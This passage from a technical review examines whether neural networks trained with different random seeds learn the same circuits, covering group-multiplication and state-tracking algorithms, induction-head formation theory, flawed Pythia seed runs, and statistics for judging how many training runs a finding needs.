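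Their proposed algorithm uses representations. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to every operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. Writing ρ(a) for the matrix of shuffle *a*, the network

1. looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b);
2. multiplies them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined shuffle;
3. scores each candidate *c* by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes *c* and adding up the diagonal of the result, which is largest when *c* is correct.

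The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. The simplest useful representation of the shuffles, called sign, assigns 1 to a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 to an odd one. If *a* is odd and *b* is even, the product of their signs is −1, so the answer must be one of the 60 odd shuffles. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and can distinguish all 120 shuffles.

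Chughtai and colleagues identified the representations in each network by comparing its output scores with the scores that each representation predicts. In their main network, the sign and standard representations together explained 85% of the variation in the scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard representation of the combined shuffle raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing activity that the algorithm did not predict left performance intact or improved it.

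Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks on the five-object shuffles, changing only the seed. Most networks learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. Several other representations appeared less often, and one six-dimensional representation never appeared. Networks also learned representations at different times and in different orders. Sign consistently came first, but the rest didn't follow a strict order from small matrices to large ones. When they trained networks with four seeds on each of seven groups, they found the same general algorithm each time, with different choices of representation.

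They describe this as evidence for "weak universality", in which networks share a family of solutions, and against "strong universality", in which every network learns the same features and circuits. A researcher who studied one run could expect another run to use representations too, but couldn't be sure which ones.

Researchers dispute even the shared family of algorithms. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, took apart networks trained on shuffles of five and six objects and found circuits based on cosets instead, which they checked with causal experiments. One coset, for example, contains all the shuffles that send the first object to the third place. A network that can tell which cosets contain the answer can find it by elimination, without multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues say that the networks were trained under identical conditions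 and that the finding refutes Chughtai and colleagues' claim of a universal algorithm. If the conditions were identical, the two teams disagree about how to interpret the same kind of network, and the seed did not cause the difference between the algorithms they reported.

### Two ways to track a series of shuffles

The best evidence that a seed can change the algorithm comes from longer series of shuffles. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each shuffle in a series of 100.

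If three objects start in the order ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, swapping the last two then gives BCA, swapping the first two again gives CBA, and moving the last object to the front gives ACB. None of the models appeared to work through shuffles one at a time like this.

Some used what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring shuffles before working out the arrangement:

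1. The first two shuffles together move the first object to the end.
2. The last two together reverse the order.
3. Moving the first object of ABC to the end gives BCA, and reversing that gives ACB.

Each layer can combine the results of the previous one, so the number of shuffles covered doubles with each layer. Four shuffles need two layers, and 100 need seven.

Other models used the parity-associative algorithm, which first narrows the possible answers by working out whether the final arrangement is odd or even. An arrangement is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to reach and even otherwise. In the example, the first three shuffles are single swaps, and moving the last object to the front takes two. The total of five is odd, so the answer must be BAC, CBA or ACB. The model then combines shuffles in pairs, as before, to find which of the three is correct. If that shows that B ends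 up last, the answer is ACB.

Several tests separated the two kinds of model:

- Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a series, then restored the original internal activity for part of the series at one layer. In some layers of the parity-associative models, this brought back some information about the original answer but not whether it was odd or even.
- A simple probe could read whether the arrangement was odd or even from the early to middle layers of parity-associative models. In associative models it could do so only at the last layer, or nowhere.
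- On series longer than those in training, parity-associative models kept getting odd and even right after they had begun to give wrong arrangements. In associative models, both kinds of accuracy failed at the same length.
- Parity-associative models had early attention heads that attended mostly to odd shuffles. Li and colleagues found no such heads in the associative models.

The main analyses used Pythia models with 160 million parameters. Both algorithms appeared even among runs that started from the same weights and differed only in the order of the training data.

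Other settings changed how likely models were to learn each algorithm. Across model sizes and up to 12 data orders, GPT-2 models were split roughly evenly between the two. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Models first trained to predict only parity (odd or even) reliably learned the parity-associative algorithm, while those first trained on artificial documents with recurring topics learned the associative one. Li and colleagues estimated these proportions by classifying models by their accuracy on inputs of different lengths after 10,000 training steps, and did not examine the internals of every model.

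They also caution that a model must pass their tests if it uses one of the algorithms, but passing doesn't prove that it does. The associative models generally coped better with longer series, a practical difference that would be lost in a coarser description where every model combines shuffles in pairs and some add a shortcut. At a finer level, parity-associative models trained on three objects grouped the six arrangements into pairs, but the pairs differed between runs.

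### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

All these comparisons start with a list of candidate algorithms, which may leave out the right one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it. It defines two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

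It is impossible to list every such model, so they approximate the definition with a score called congruity:

1. Find the circuit that each model uses for the task.
2. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. These should still use the same algorithm.
3. Check whether two variants of the same model have more similar internal activity than variants of different models. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activity into the other's.
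4. Repeat this *n* times in each direction, and count the *s* comparisons in which the variants of the same model were closer.

The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share an algorithm, variants of the same model should be closer in only about half the comparisons. With *n* = 50 there are 100 comparisons, so *s* would be about 50 and the score about 1. The score is 0.2 if variants of the same model are closer in 90 comparisons, and 0 if they are closer in all 100.

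Sun and Toneva checked the score on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They then made 100 model variants of each. Pairs of models with the same procedure had high scores. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. The score can therefore show that two algorithms are related, but a researcher still has to decide whether 0.43 is high enough to call them the same.

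They then applied it to indirect object identification, a task for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 and another in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. These comparisons were between models of different sizes and designs, not different seeds of one model.

The score could be misleading if used to compare seeds. Suppose two runs add numbers in the same way, but one uses frequency 17 and the other frequency 3. No linear transformation can turn a wave of one frequency into a wave of the other, so the score would probably be low, even though McCracken and colleagues would count the runs as using the same algorithm. The flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied can make the opposite error and match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use. The result of any such test therefore depends on which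 transformations researchers allow, and they need to base that choice on which differences between runs should count.

### Slow and fast runs

In the shuffle-tracking experiments, the timing of learning was linked to which algorithm a model learned. Parity-associative models first learned to tell whether the whole series of shuffles was odd or even and later learned the full arrangement, whereas associative models learned both together and tended to finish sooner.

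On other tasks, seeds differ widely in timing, but the results don't show whether the algorithm differs too. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 seeds on each of several small tasks. In one, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, the set-up in which Nanda and colleagues had found the clock. In another, a network had to learn which three of 40 bits determined the answer. Both tasks usually produce grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones.

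Some of the addition runs reached 90% accuracy on new sums thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before others. Hu and colleagues divided the runs into states using the hidden Markov method that van der Wal and colleagues later applied to PolyPythias. Every addition run started in the same state and reached low loss in the same later state. The fastest runs went directly from one to the other, while slower runs passed through one or two extra states, which Hu and colleagues call detours.

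The routes separated just after the networks had memorized their examples. The overall size of the weights then fell by about 1.7 standard deviations in the fast runs, but by either too little (0.6) or too much (2.1) in the slow ones. The three-bit task also had a detour, in which the weights grew while those of the faster runs shrank.

Time spent in each state explained about 98% of the variation in convergence time for the addition runs and 96% for the three-bit task. Some of this fit is expected, because a run that converges late must spend longer in the states before convergence. The states describe slow runs, but the analysis doesn't show that entering a particular state caused the delay.

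Accuracy may also rise at a different time from when the circuit forms. When Chughtai and colleagues followed a network learning to combine shuffles, the general algorithm was already taking shape while the network still failed on new examples. Accuracy jumped later, as the network discarded what it had memorized. Two of Hu and colleagues' runs could therefore have formed the circuit at about the same time and differed mainly in how quickly they discarded the memorized answers. Hu and colleagues measured general statistics of the weights and did not look for the circuit, so their results can't show whether a run was delayed because the circuit formed late or because the memorized answers took longer to disappear.

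The delays depended heavily on the training set-up. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalization, which keeps the scale of a network's internal activity steady, and reduced the batch size, the addition networks converged about 30 times faster. With these changes, all the runs passed through the same series of states, and convergence times varied little across seeds.

The reverse also worked. Forty image classifiers trained in the usual way all followed the same route. When Hu and colleagues removed batch normalization and the connections that let signals skip layers, the runs took different routes. Those that made the faster transition converged after an average of 3,530 steps (standard deviation 460), and those that made the slower one after 7,260 (standard deviation 3,010). Changing the set-up can therefore make training sensitive to the seed on a task where the seed previously had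 almost no effect.

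## Why runs diverge: theory and experiments on the starting weights

Pretraining runs with different seeds form the same kinds of attention head at about the same time, but not always in the same layer. This may be because a small difference in the starting weights barely changes when a circuit forms, but can determine which of several equally good circuits gets ahead. Simple equations show how this could happen, and researchers have mapped the effect in a very small transformer. It is harder to test in full language models, partly because three public runs designed to isolate the effect of the starting weights fail to do so.

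### A toy model of growth

Andrew Saxe and colleagues studied deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. With two layers, a learned pattern at first grows in proportion to its current strength, because each layer learns faster when the other passes more of the signal. The equations below are an illustration based on that result, not a model of a real transformer.

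Suppose a circuit has strength *u*, where 0 means absent and 1 means fully formed. It starts at a small value ε and grows as

du/dt = s × u, so u(t) = ε × e^(st).

The growth rate *s* reflects how much the circuit would help the model and how fast training moves the weights. The circuit reaches strength 1 at

t = (1/s) × ln(1/ε).

If the growth rate *s* is 1, a circuit with a starting strength ε of 0.01 takes 4.61 units of time to form, and one that starts at 0.02 takes 3.91. Doubling the starting strength shortens the time by only 15%, while doubling the growth rate halves it. A new seed changes ε but not the text collection, batch size or learning rate, which mostly determine *s*. This fits the finding by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider that training settings affect when induction heads emerge far more than the seed does.

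Now suppose two circuits, with strengths *u* and *v*, can both remove the same error. As either grows, less error remains to drive the other:

du/dt = s × u × (1 − u − v)

dv/dt = s × v × (1 − u − v)

Both circuits grow by the same percentage at every moment until their strengths add up to 1, so the ratio between the two never changes. If they start at 0.02 and 0.01, they finish at about 0.67 and 0.33, with the stronger circuit still twice as strong as the other.

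The contest becomes more one-sided if each circuit has three parts that are useless without one another, as in an induction circuit. Each part then grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so if all three are equally strong, *u* in the growth equation becomes *u*². The same starting strengths now lead to about 0.98 and 0.02. Formation time also becomes more sensitive to the starting strength ε. Without a competitor or any slowdown near the end, a circuit takes (1/s) × (1/ε − 1) to form, so doubling ε roughly halves the time.

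A decisive winner and stable timing are easier to reconcile when a model has many candidate circuits. If a model has 50 candidates whose starting strengths are the absolute values of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the standard deviation of any one candidate's strength across seeds is about 76% of its mean. For the strongest of the 50, it is only about 17%, which would change formation time by about 4% under the first growth equation and 17% under the second. Each candidate is equally likely to be the strongest. Real candidates share heads, so they aren't independent, but having many of them could still keep timing stable while the circuit's location changes between seeds.

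### Weights that training does not leave

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, study real attention heads instead of toy circuits. They use "block-list" tasks, in which the model receives a list of short blocks of tokens and has to complete the last one. In the simplest version, which an induction head can solve, the blocks are pairs. For example, if the model receives "ab", "gh", "cd" and then "g", the answer is "h". Harder versions require following a chain of pairs or matching several tokens at once.

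These tasks have two symmetries. Consistently exchanging one token for another leaves the task unchanged, and so does moving the blocks further apart. Training averaged over all possible sequences therefore does not favor particular tokens or absolute positions. It can only strengthen or weaken a few general actions, such as "attend to the previous position" or "attend to the place where an earlier head found this token".

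Musat and colleagues use the name Invariant Manifold of Inductive Reasoning for the set of weights made up entirely of such actions. They prove that if a model's weights start in this set, gradient descent keeps them there. For a model with two layers and one head per layer, 28 numbers are enough to describe the attention and output weights, however wide the model is.

The proof covers an idealized form of training in which every update uses the average over all possible data instead of a random batch, and the weights that carry copied information from one position to another are fixed. The paper sketches an extension where those weights are trained but doesn't prove it in full.

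An ordinary random start is also outside the set. In their experiments, Musat and colleagues observed that training moves outside weights towards the set, but they do not prove that it does. We therefore can't predict from the theorem alone what will happen with an ordinary seed.

In the two-layer experiments, learning was concentrated in four of the 28 directions. Three formed an induction head, and the fourth encoded which token usually follows another. When the researchers restricted training to these four directions, the model learned much as it had before.

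An earlier paper from the same group, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), found a similar simplification. It proved that training in a two-layer model stayed within 19 dimensions, and observed that only three of these produced the induction head. It also proved that, when only those three could change, they emerged in a fixed order, over a time that grew with the square of the context length. The proof starts every weight at zero, so it does not compare different random starting weights.

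This formation-time result does not carry over directly to pretraining, where Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts made induction heads appear after fewer updates. In the theoretical task, the model predicts only one answer per sequence, so a longer context mainly adds irrelevant pairs. In pretraining, a longer stretch of ordinary text also gives the model more tokens to predict and more repetitions to learn from.

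### How one circuit starves another

The assumption that a winning circuit removes the error driving its competitor also has a counterpart in the theory. Musat and colleagues consider a model that can answer by memorizing common pairs or by copying from the context with an induction head. Memorizing needs only one of the four directions, and in their experiments it came first. Once it works, the examples it solves provide almost no gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights. The gradient left for the induction circuit is

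remaining gradient = (f_r + (1 − f_r) × f_v) × original gradient.

Here f_r is the fraction of questions about rare tokens, which the model can't memorize, and f_v is the chance that a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. If both are 10%, the induction circuit receives 19% of its original gradient. In the first toy equation, cutting the growth rate to 19% of its original value would make the remaining growth take about five times as long.

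The formula becomes exact only when memorization is complete and the vocabulary is very large. The proof also assumes that a token's usual partner doesn't appear elsewhere in the context. Musat and colleagues did not enforce this condition in their experiments, which used only 16 common tokens, so the error neglected in the proof may not have been small.

Repeating the relevant pair has the opposite effect. If the pair appears *b* times, the induction circuit's gradient is about *b* times larger, as long as the repetitions make up a small part of the context.

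All these quantities are properties of the text. A seed that reshuffles the same documents changes the order in which the model sees them, but hardly changes the overall frequency of rare tokens or repetitions. This is a more specific reason why runs with different seeds might share a growth rate, and therefore a similar formation time.

### Three induction circuits in one model

Musat and colleagues used a three-layer model with one head per layer to see how starting weights affect the outcome. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so it could form in any of three pairs of layers.

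| Layers used | Attends to the previous token | Finds the match | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | α, β, γ |
| 1 and 3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | α, β′, γ′ |
| 2 and 3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | α′, β″, γ′ |

The α parts make a head attend to the previous token. The β parts make a later head search the first head's output, and the γ parts turn the result into an answer. All three circuits carry out the same algorithm in different places.

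The researchers mapped which circuit wins as follows:

1. They gave β and β″ random starting strengths between 0 and 0.6 and set every other part to zero.
2. They trained the model on sequences of four pairs followed by a question, using only rare tokens so that memorizing couldn't help. After every step, they removed any change outside the seven parts in the table.
3. They stopped when the loss fell below 0.5, or after 12,000 steps.
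4. They rebuilt the trained model three times, each time keeping the parts of only one circuit. The version with the lowest loss identified the winner.

They repeated this several thousand times and plotted the winning circuit for each pair of starting strengths. The map has three large regions, each with a different winner. The region for layers 2 and 3 has sharp boundaries with the other two, so a small change in starting strength there can switch the winner. The boundary between the other two regions is blurred.

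Whether a circuit wins seems to depend on more than how strong its own parts are at the start. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to win when β″, which is part of it, is large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 seems to benefit from a large β, which it doesn't use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need both β and β″ to be large, although it uses only β.

Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuits sometimes help one another. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share α, so either can strengthen a part that the other needs. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both because it needs the same heads to do different jobs. A large β″ might therefore help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3.

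The researchers also plotted the strengths of all seven parts during training for 12 seeds, and they say the curves appear to support their account. These 12 runs are examples of how the competition develops, while the map comes from the much larger set of runs. A stronger test would weaken one circuit during training and check whether the predicted competitor benefits.

Each model gets a single label even if it uses both circuits, which may also partly explain the blurred boundary on the map. Because β′ always starts at zero, the map can't show whether the circuit in layers 1 and 3 would win if its own matching part started out strong.

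Even so, these experiments are direct evidence that the starting weights can determine where a circuit forms. The main uncertainty is how far this applies to ordinary training. The three-layer experiment allowed only seven directions to change, out of 100 by the same count that gives 28 for two layers. An ordinary seed sets starting values for all 100 and for the many directions outside the set.

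### Pythia runs with separate seeds

The main PolyPythias seeds change the starting weights and the data order together, so van der Wal and colleagues also released six 160M-parameter runs intended to separate the two effects. According to their notes, three "data-seed" runs differ from the original model only in data order, and three "weight-seed" runs differ only in starting weights.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the weight-seed runs don't isolate the effect of the starting weights. At step 0, the runs' weights differ from the original model's as much as independent random numbers would. At step 1, they match the original's exactly, so something had reset them.

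Tang and colleagues also checked that the later checkpoints descend from the reset weights. The model's table of token embeddings has spare rows that no token uses. Training changes these rows only through weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero. In all three runs, the spare rows at the end of training point in almost exactly the same direction as those in the reset weights.

The weight-seed runs are not exact copies of the original, though. Their optimizer, Adam, updates the weights using running averages of earlier gradients. These averages apparently still included the first gradient from the discarded weights, which changed the next updates. By the end of training, this brief disturbance, together with any differences in rounding, had moved the weights about as far from the original run's as a new data order did in the data-seed runs. This resembles the one-bit experiment by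 Summers and Dinneen, but in a language model.

The data-seed runs start from the original weights and use different data orders, so researchers can use them to study the effect of data order. But "data-seed1" was supposed to have the same data order as the main run "seed1", and it doesn't. Researchers therefore can't pair the data-seed runs with the main runs to isolate the effect of the starting weights.

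The fault affects at least one published comparison. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used all six runs in a study of which training examples move a model towards its final weights. They define the influence of an update as

influence = ‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_{t+1}‖²,

where θ_t and θ_{t+1} are the weights before and after the update and θ* is the final set. The influence is positive if the update brings the model closer to where it will finish. Examples from literature pointed more strongly towards the final weights early in training, and examples from science and technology did so later.

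Nishida and colleagues found this pattern broadly across 18 models and treated the weight-seed runs as a separate test of the starting weights. Those runs don't provide that test, because they all shared the original's starting weights after step 0. The general finding doesn't depend on them, since the study also includes ordinary PolyPythias runs, which change both the starting weights and the data order. However, the finding concerns training data and doesn't show whether the models formed the same circuits.

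Tang and colleagues trained replacement models with different starting weights but the original data order. They also reran the original model with the same seed and training software version, but on eight GPUs instead of 32, and got a different model. When they tested whether one model could pass a preference to another, the rerun was only about as compatible with the original as a model with the same starting weights and a different data order.

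The published original is therefore a poor baseline for the replacements, since hardware could explain part of any difference. The rerun is a better baseline for the two replacements that used the same hardware and software version. A third replacement used newer software and a different learning-rate schedule, so those changes could also explain any difference in its results. Tang and colleagues did not look for circuits in any of these models.

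The faulty runs could still be useful because they share the original run's data order and, from step 1, its starting weights. If a head forms in a different layer in one of them, a small disturbance to the optimizer or the arithmetic must be enough to move it.

### How long the starting weights matter

An early advantage lasts only if later training doesn't erase it. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in image classifiers by varying the overall scale of the starting weights. Their main experiments used 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten seeds per setting. They averaged the test accuracy at each scale and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. A large gap means that the trained network still depends on its starting scale.

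With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a batch size of 128 and a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale of starting weights to 58.6% at the largest. Training accuracy was at least 99.5% throughout, so the networks had learned their training examples but were still affected by their starting weights. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed the gap. Other methods reduced it much more, as the table shows in percentage points.

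| Training method | Gap at batch size 16 | Gap at batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Das and colleagues argue that the number of training steps is a poor measure of how much a network has forgotten. They propose three measures, each of which adds up a different effect over the run:

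- random variation between batches: (1/b) × Σ η²
- a penalty on large weights: λ × Σ η
- an adaptive optimizer such as Adam: Σ η

Here *b* is the batch size, η is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the penalty. Raising the learning rate tenfold makes the first measure grow 100 times faster, while training ten times longer at the original rate increases it only tenfold. When the researchers plotted dependence on the starting scale against these measures, the curves for different batch sizes roughly lined up.

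Das and colleagues measured the effect of the starting scale, averaging over seeds before comparing scales. Their measure could be zero even if every seed produced a different circuit, so their result doesn't show that Pythia models, which use both Adam and weight decay, quickly forget their starting weights. In the first toy competition, multiplying both starting strengths by the same number changes the timing but leaves their ratio, and therefore the winner, unchanged. The spare rows in the Pythia embeddings also show that weight decay can erase size while preserving direction, though only in weights that the text never affects.

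The preference tests give more direct evidence about language models. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favour an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on those numbers. They counted the preference as transferred if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any of the control students did. The preference transferred in 47% of runs when the teacher and student, both Pythia models, shared starting weights but not data order, in 16% when they shared data order but not starting weights, and in 19% when they shared neither.

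Sharing starting weights therefore still made a difference after 143,000 training steps, which suggests that pretraining had not erased their influence entirely. In another model family, however, transfer was more common between models that shared only the text collection (48%) than between models that shared only the starting weights (37%). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because replacing the whole collection is a larger change than reordering it. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its numbers, even using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. None of these tests shows whether sharing starting weights also leads to the same circuit.

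### Applying the theory to pretrained models

The theory plausibly explains why 1-back heads appear near step 1,000 in every PolyPythias run but sometimes in different layers. The training text and settings would determine roughly when the heads form, and small advantages in the starting weights would determine where. The theory could also explain why two of the four small transformers studied by Wang, Baker and colleagues had two induction heads while the others had one, because two circuits may both survive if they help each other or start with similar strengths.

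Researchers could also test the growth equation by checking whether the gap between seeds, in steps, is larger for circuits that take longer to form. The equation predicts this because doubling the starting strength from 0.01 to 0.02 brings formation forward by 15% whatever the growth rate. For a circuit that forms around step 1,000, that is 150 steps and would usually fall between Pythia's checkpoints, but for one that forms around step 100,000, it would be 15,000 steps and easy to see.

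In the 160M models, the ability to pass a preference through numbers stayed weak for much of training and then rose sharply, at different times in different runs. This fits the prediction, but a preference test doesn't measure a circuit, and the learning rate also changes during training, which may contribute to the rise. When Tang and colleagues reran the original model with a different learning-rate schedule, the ability improved much less.

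The theory is less helpful for runs in which a circuit fails to form. Musat and colleagues assign a winner to every run on their map, so the map has no separate outcome for failed runs. Starvation might explain some failures if a memorized solution leaves too little gradient for a better circuit to form before training ends. But the formula depends on the data, so it can't by itself explain why some seeds succeed and others fail on the same data.

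The theory also does not account for data order, which alone could change which algorithm a model learned in the shuffle-tracking experiments by Li, Guo and Andreas. The theorem that training stays within the small set of weights uses the average over all data, so order has no effect in it. Perhaps a few unusual batches can push a run that starts near a sharp boundary to the other side. Musat and colleagues did not test this, and their map compares locations for one algorithm, not two different algorithms.

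No one has shown that the starting strengths of candidate circuits predict where heads form in a pretrained language model. Researchers could first measure those strengths at step 0 in the 14M runs, whose strongest 1-back heads formed in different layers. If the strengths predicted the layer, researchers could then change the strengths before training, keep the data order fixed, and see whether the head formed in a different layer.

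## What a finding from one run supports

Researchers usually find a circuit in one trained model, but often describe it as a fact about language models in general. How far such a finding extends depends partly on how many training runs they examine, because a handful of runs can easily miss an uncommon outcome. It also depends on which other models they mean the claim to cover, and on whether repeating their analysis on the same model would produce the same result.

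### How many runs are enough

Suppose a circuit forms in a fraction *p* of runs that differ only in their seed. If the runs are independent, it forms in all *n* of them with probability pⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on the circuit's frequency:

p = 0.05^(1/n).

If the circuit forms in 10 of 10 runs, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on how often it forms is 74%, so a circuit that is missing from a quarter of all runs could still appear in all ten. If it forms in 1 of 1, the bound is 5%, so a single success shows that the circuit can form but gives almost no information about how often it does.

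Uncommon outcomes are also easy to miss. An outcome with frequency *f* is absent from all *n* runs with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A 10% outcome has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs, and a researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A 1% outcome requires 299 runs for the same chance, which is practical only for small models.

| Runs | Lower bound if the circuit forms in all of them | Chance of missing a 10% outcome |
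|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 55% | 59% |
| 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 25 | 89% | 7% |
| 50 | 94% | 0.5% |

Seeing an outcome twice also gives only a rough estimate of its frequency. Two of the ten PolyPythias runs at 410M were outliers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56% (a two-sided 95% interval). Across all 50 PolyPythias runs, the same two outliers give an interval of about 0.5% to 14%, but only if the rate is the same at every model size. That both were 410M models is weak evidence against this, because if all 50 runs were equally likely to be outliers, two outliers would be the same size 18% of the time.

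Comparisons between groups of runs need even more seeds. At 410M, seven of ten runs solved every version of a copying task. Suppose all ten did so at another size. If size made no difference, all three failures would still fall in the same group 21% of the time. With 20 runs per size and six failures, the chance of all six falling in the same group would be about 2%.

If the formation times of *n* runs and one new run come from the same distribution, the new run's time has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside the range of the others. This holds for any distribution without ties. The chance is one in two after three runs and still one in five after nine.

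These figures apply only to runs with the same settings. Bethard warns that varying the seed alone samples "a small biased slice" of the models an architecture can produce, because researchers could also change the learning rate and other settings. Of 85 language-processing papers Bethard reviewed, 24 used a single fixed seed and another 24 compared models by varying only the seed. Bethard was writing about performance, but the same limit applies to circuits, because running ten seeds at one learning rate can't show what happens at another.

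### Heads and checkpoints are not extra runs

A single run can provide thousands of measurements, but they all test the same seed. For example, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) found 11 strong induction heads among the 384 attention heads in a Pythia 410M model. These count as one success, not 11, in estimating how often the circuit forms, because the heads came from the same random initialization and learned from the same text. They also affect one another, since an induction head needs a previous-token head, and one successful head can remove the error that would have trained another.

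Checkpoints depend on one another too, because each continues from the weights of the one before. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters:

effective number = K × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Here *K* is the number of runs, *m* is the number of measurements per run and *r* is the correlation between measurements from the same run. With ten runs, 154 checkpoints each and a correlation of 0.9, the 1,540 measurements give about as much information as 11 independent ones. Extra checkpoints help to pin down when a circuit forms in a given run, but measuring how much that date varies between runs requires more runs.

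Comparing runs in pairs can create the same problem. Trott used a regression to examine which pairs of runs have similar 1-back trajectories. The 36 runs form 630 pairs, but each run belongs to 35 of them, so one unusual run affects 35 data points. An ordinary regression treats the pairs as independent, so its estimates look more precise than they are.

### Absent, late or lost

A circuit that is absent at the end of training might have formed later. Suppose it has the same small chance of forming at every step, with an average wait of 100,000 steps. At step 143,000, where Pythia's training ends, 24% of runs would still lack it. After twice as many steps, 6% would.

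When a circuit has not formed by the last measurement of a run, statisticians call the observation censored, meaning that the formation time is later than that measurement by an unknown amount. Dropping these runs makes the circuit seem to form sooner and more reliably than it does. It is better to report, for example, that the circuit formed in eight of ten runs by step 143,000. The median formation time can still be calculated, because it depends only on the fifth and sixth runs to form the circuit, but the mean can't be, because it requires all ten times.

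Training for longer is a useful test but can't prove that a circuit is impossible. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a model may stop changing before it has had enough time to form the circuit.

The circuit may also have formed and then disappeared. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads in OLMoE 1B-7B, an open language model. At the earliest available checkpoint, the two strongest heads put more than 150 times as much attention on the token an induction head should copy as they would have if they spread their attention evenly. By the end of training, the ratio had fallen to 3 for one head and 1 for the other. The model still had an induction circuit, but a researcher who looked only at the last checkpoint would not know that these two heads had once been its strongest.

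### Resampling seeds and test items together

Researchers also need to allow for their choice of test questions. If 25 models answer the same 60 questions, the resulting 1,500 answers aren't independent, because a hard question lowers every model's score. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap for this situation. It estimates the uncertainty in an average score as follows:

1. Draw as many seeds as there are in the study, at random and with repeats allowed. Some models will appear more than once and others not at all.
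2. Separately, draw as many test items as there are in the test, again allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the average score of the drawn models on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this many times. The spread of the averages estimates the error in the original one.

In symbols, each repetition calculates

θ* = (1 / (n_s × n_x)) × Σ_j Σ_i score(seed_j*, item_i*),

where n_s is the number of seeds, n_x is the number of test items and the asterisks mark random draws.

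Sellam and colleagues applied the method to gender bias in models that identify whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how strongly each model's associations between occupations and gender correlated with real employment figures. Among the original 25 MultiBERTs models, the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher with only one model could have reported either a weak bias or a strong one.

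Each model then continued training on text in which the gendered pronouns had been swapped. The comparison was paired by seed, so each repetition used the same seeds and occupations before and after this training. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and it rose in only 0.1% of repetitions.

They also trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start and compared them with the 25 retrained ones. These models had no natural pairs, so the researchers drew the seeds for each group separately. The new models had a lower average correlation, 0.19 compared with 0.26, but the strength of the evidence depended on what the researchers resampled:

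| What varies between repetitions | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

A difference this large could easily be due to chance when both sources of uncertainty are taken into account. Someone who considered only the seeds would have been confident that training from the start was better.

The method has been proven to work only for scores that are averages over test items. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that it also works for other measures, which would include the correlation in their own example. The method also needs enough seeds. If a circuit forms in 10 of 10 runs, every resample contains ten successes, so the method would estimate the circuit's frequency as exactly 100% with no uncertainty. The binomial bound of 74% is more informative in that case. And if a researcher compares many new models with one old one,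 resampling can't measure how much the old model's result would vary with its seed.

### When the analysis varies

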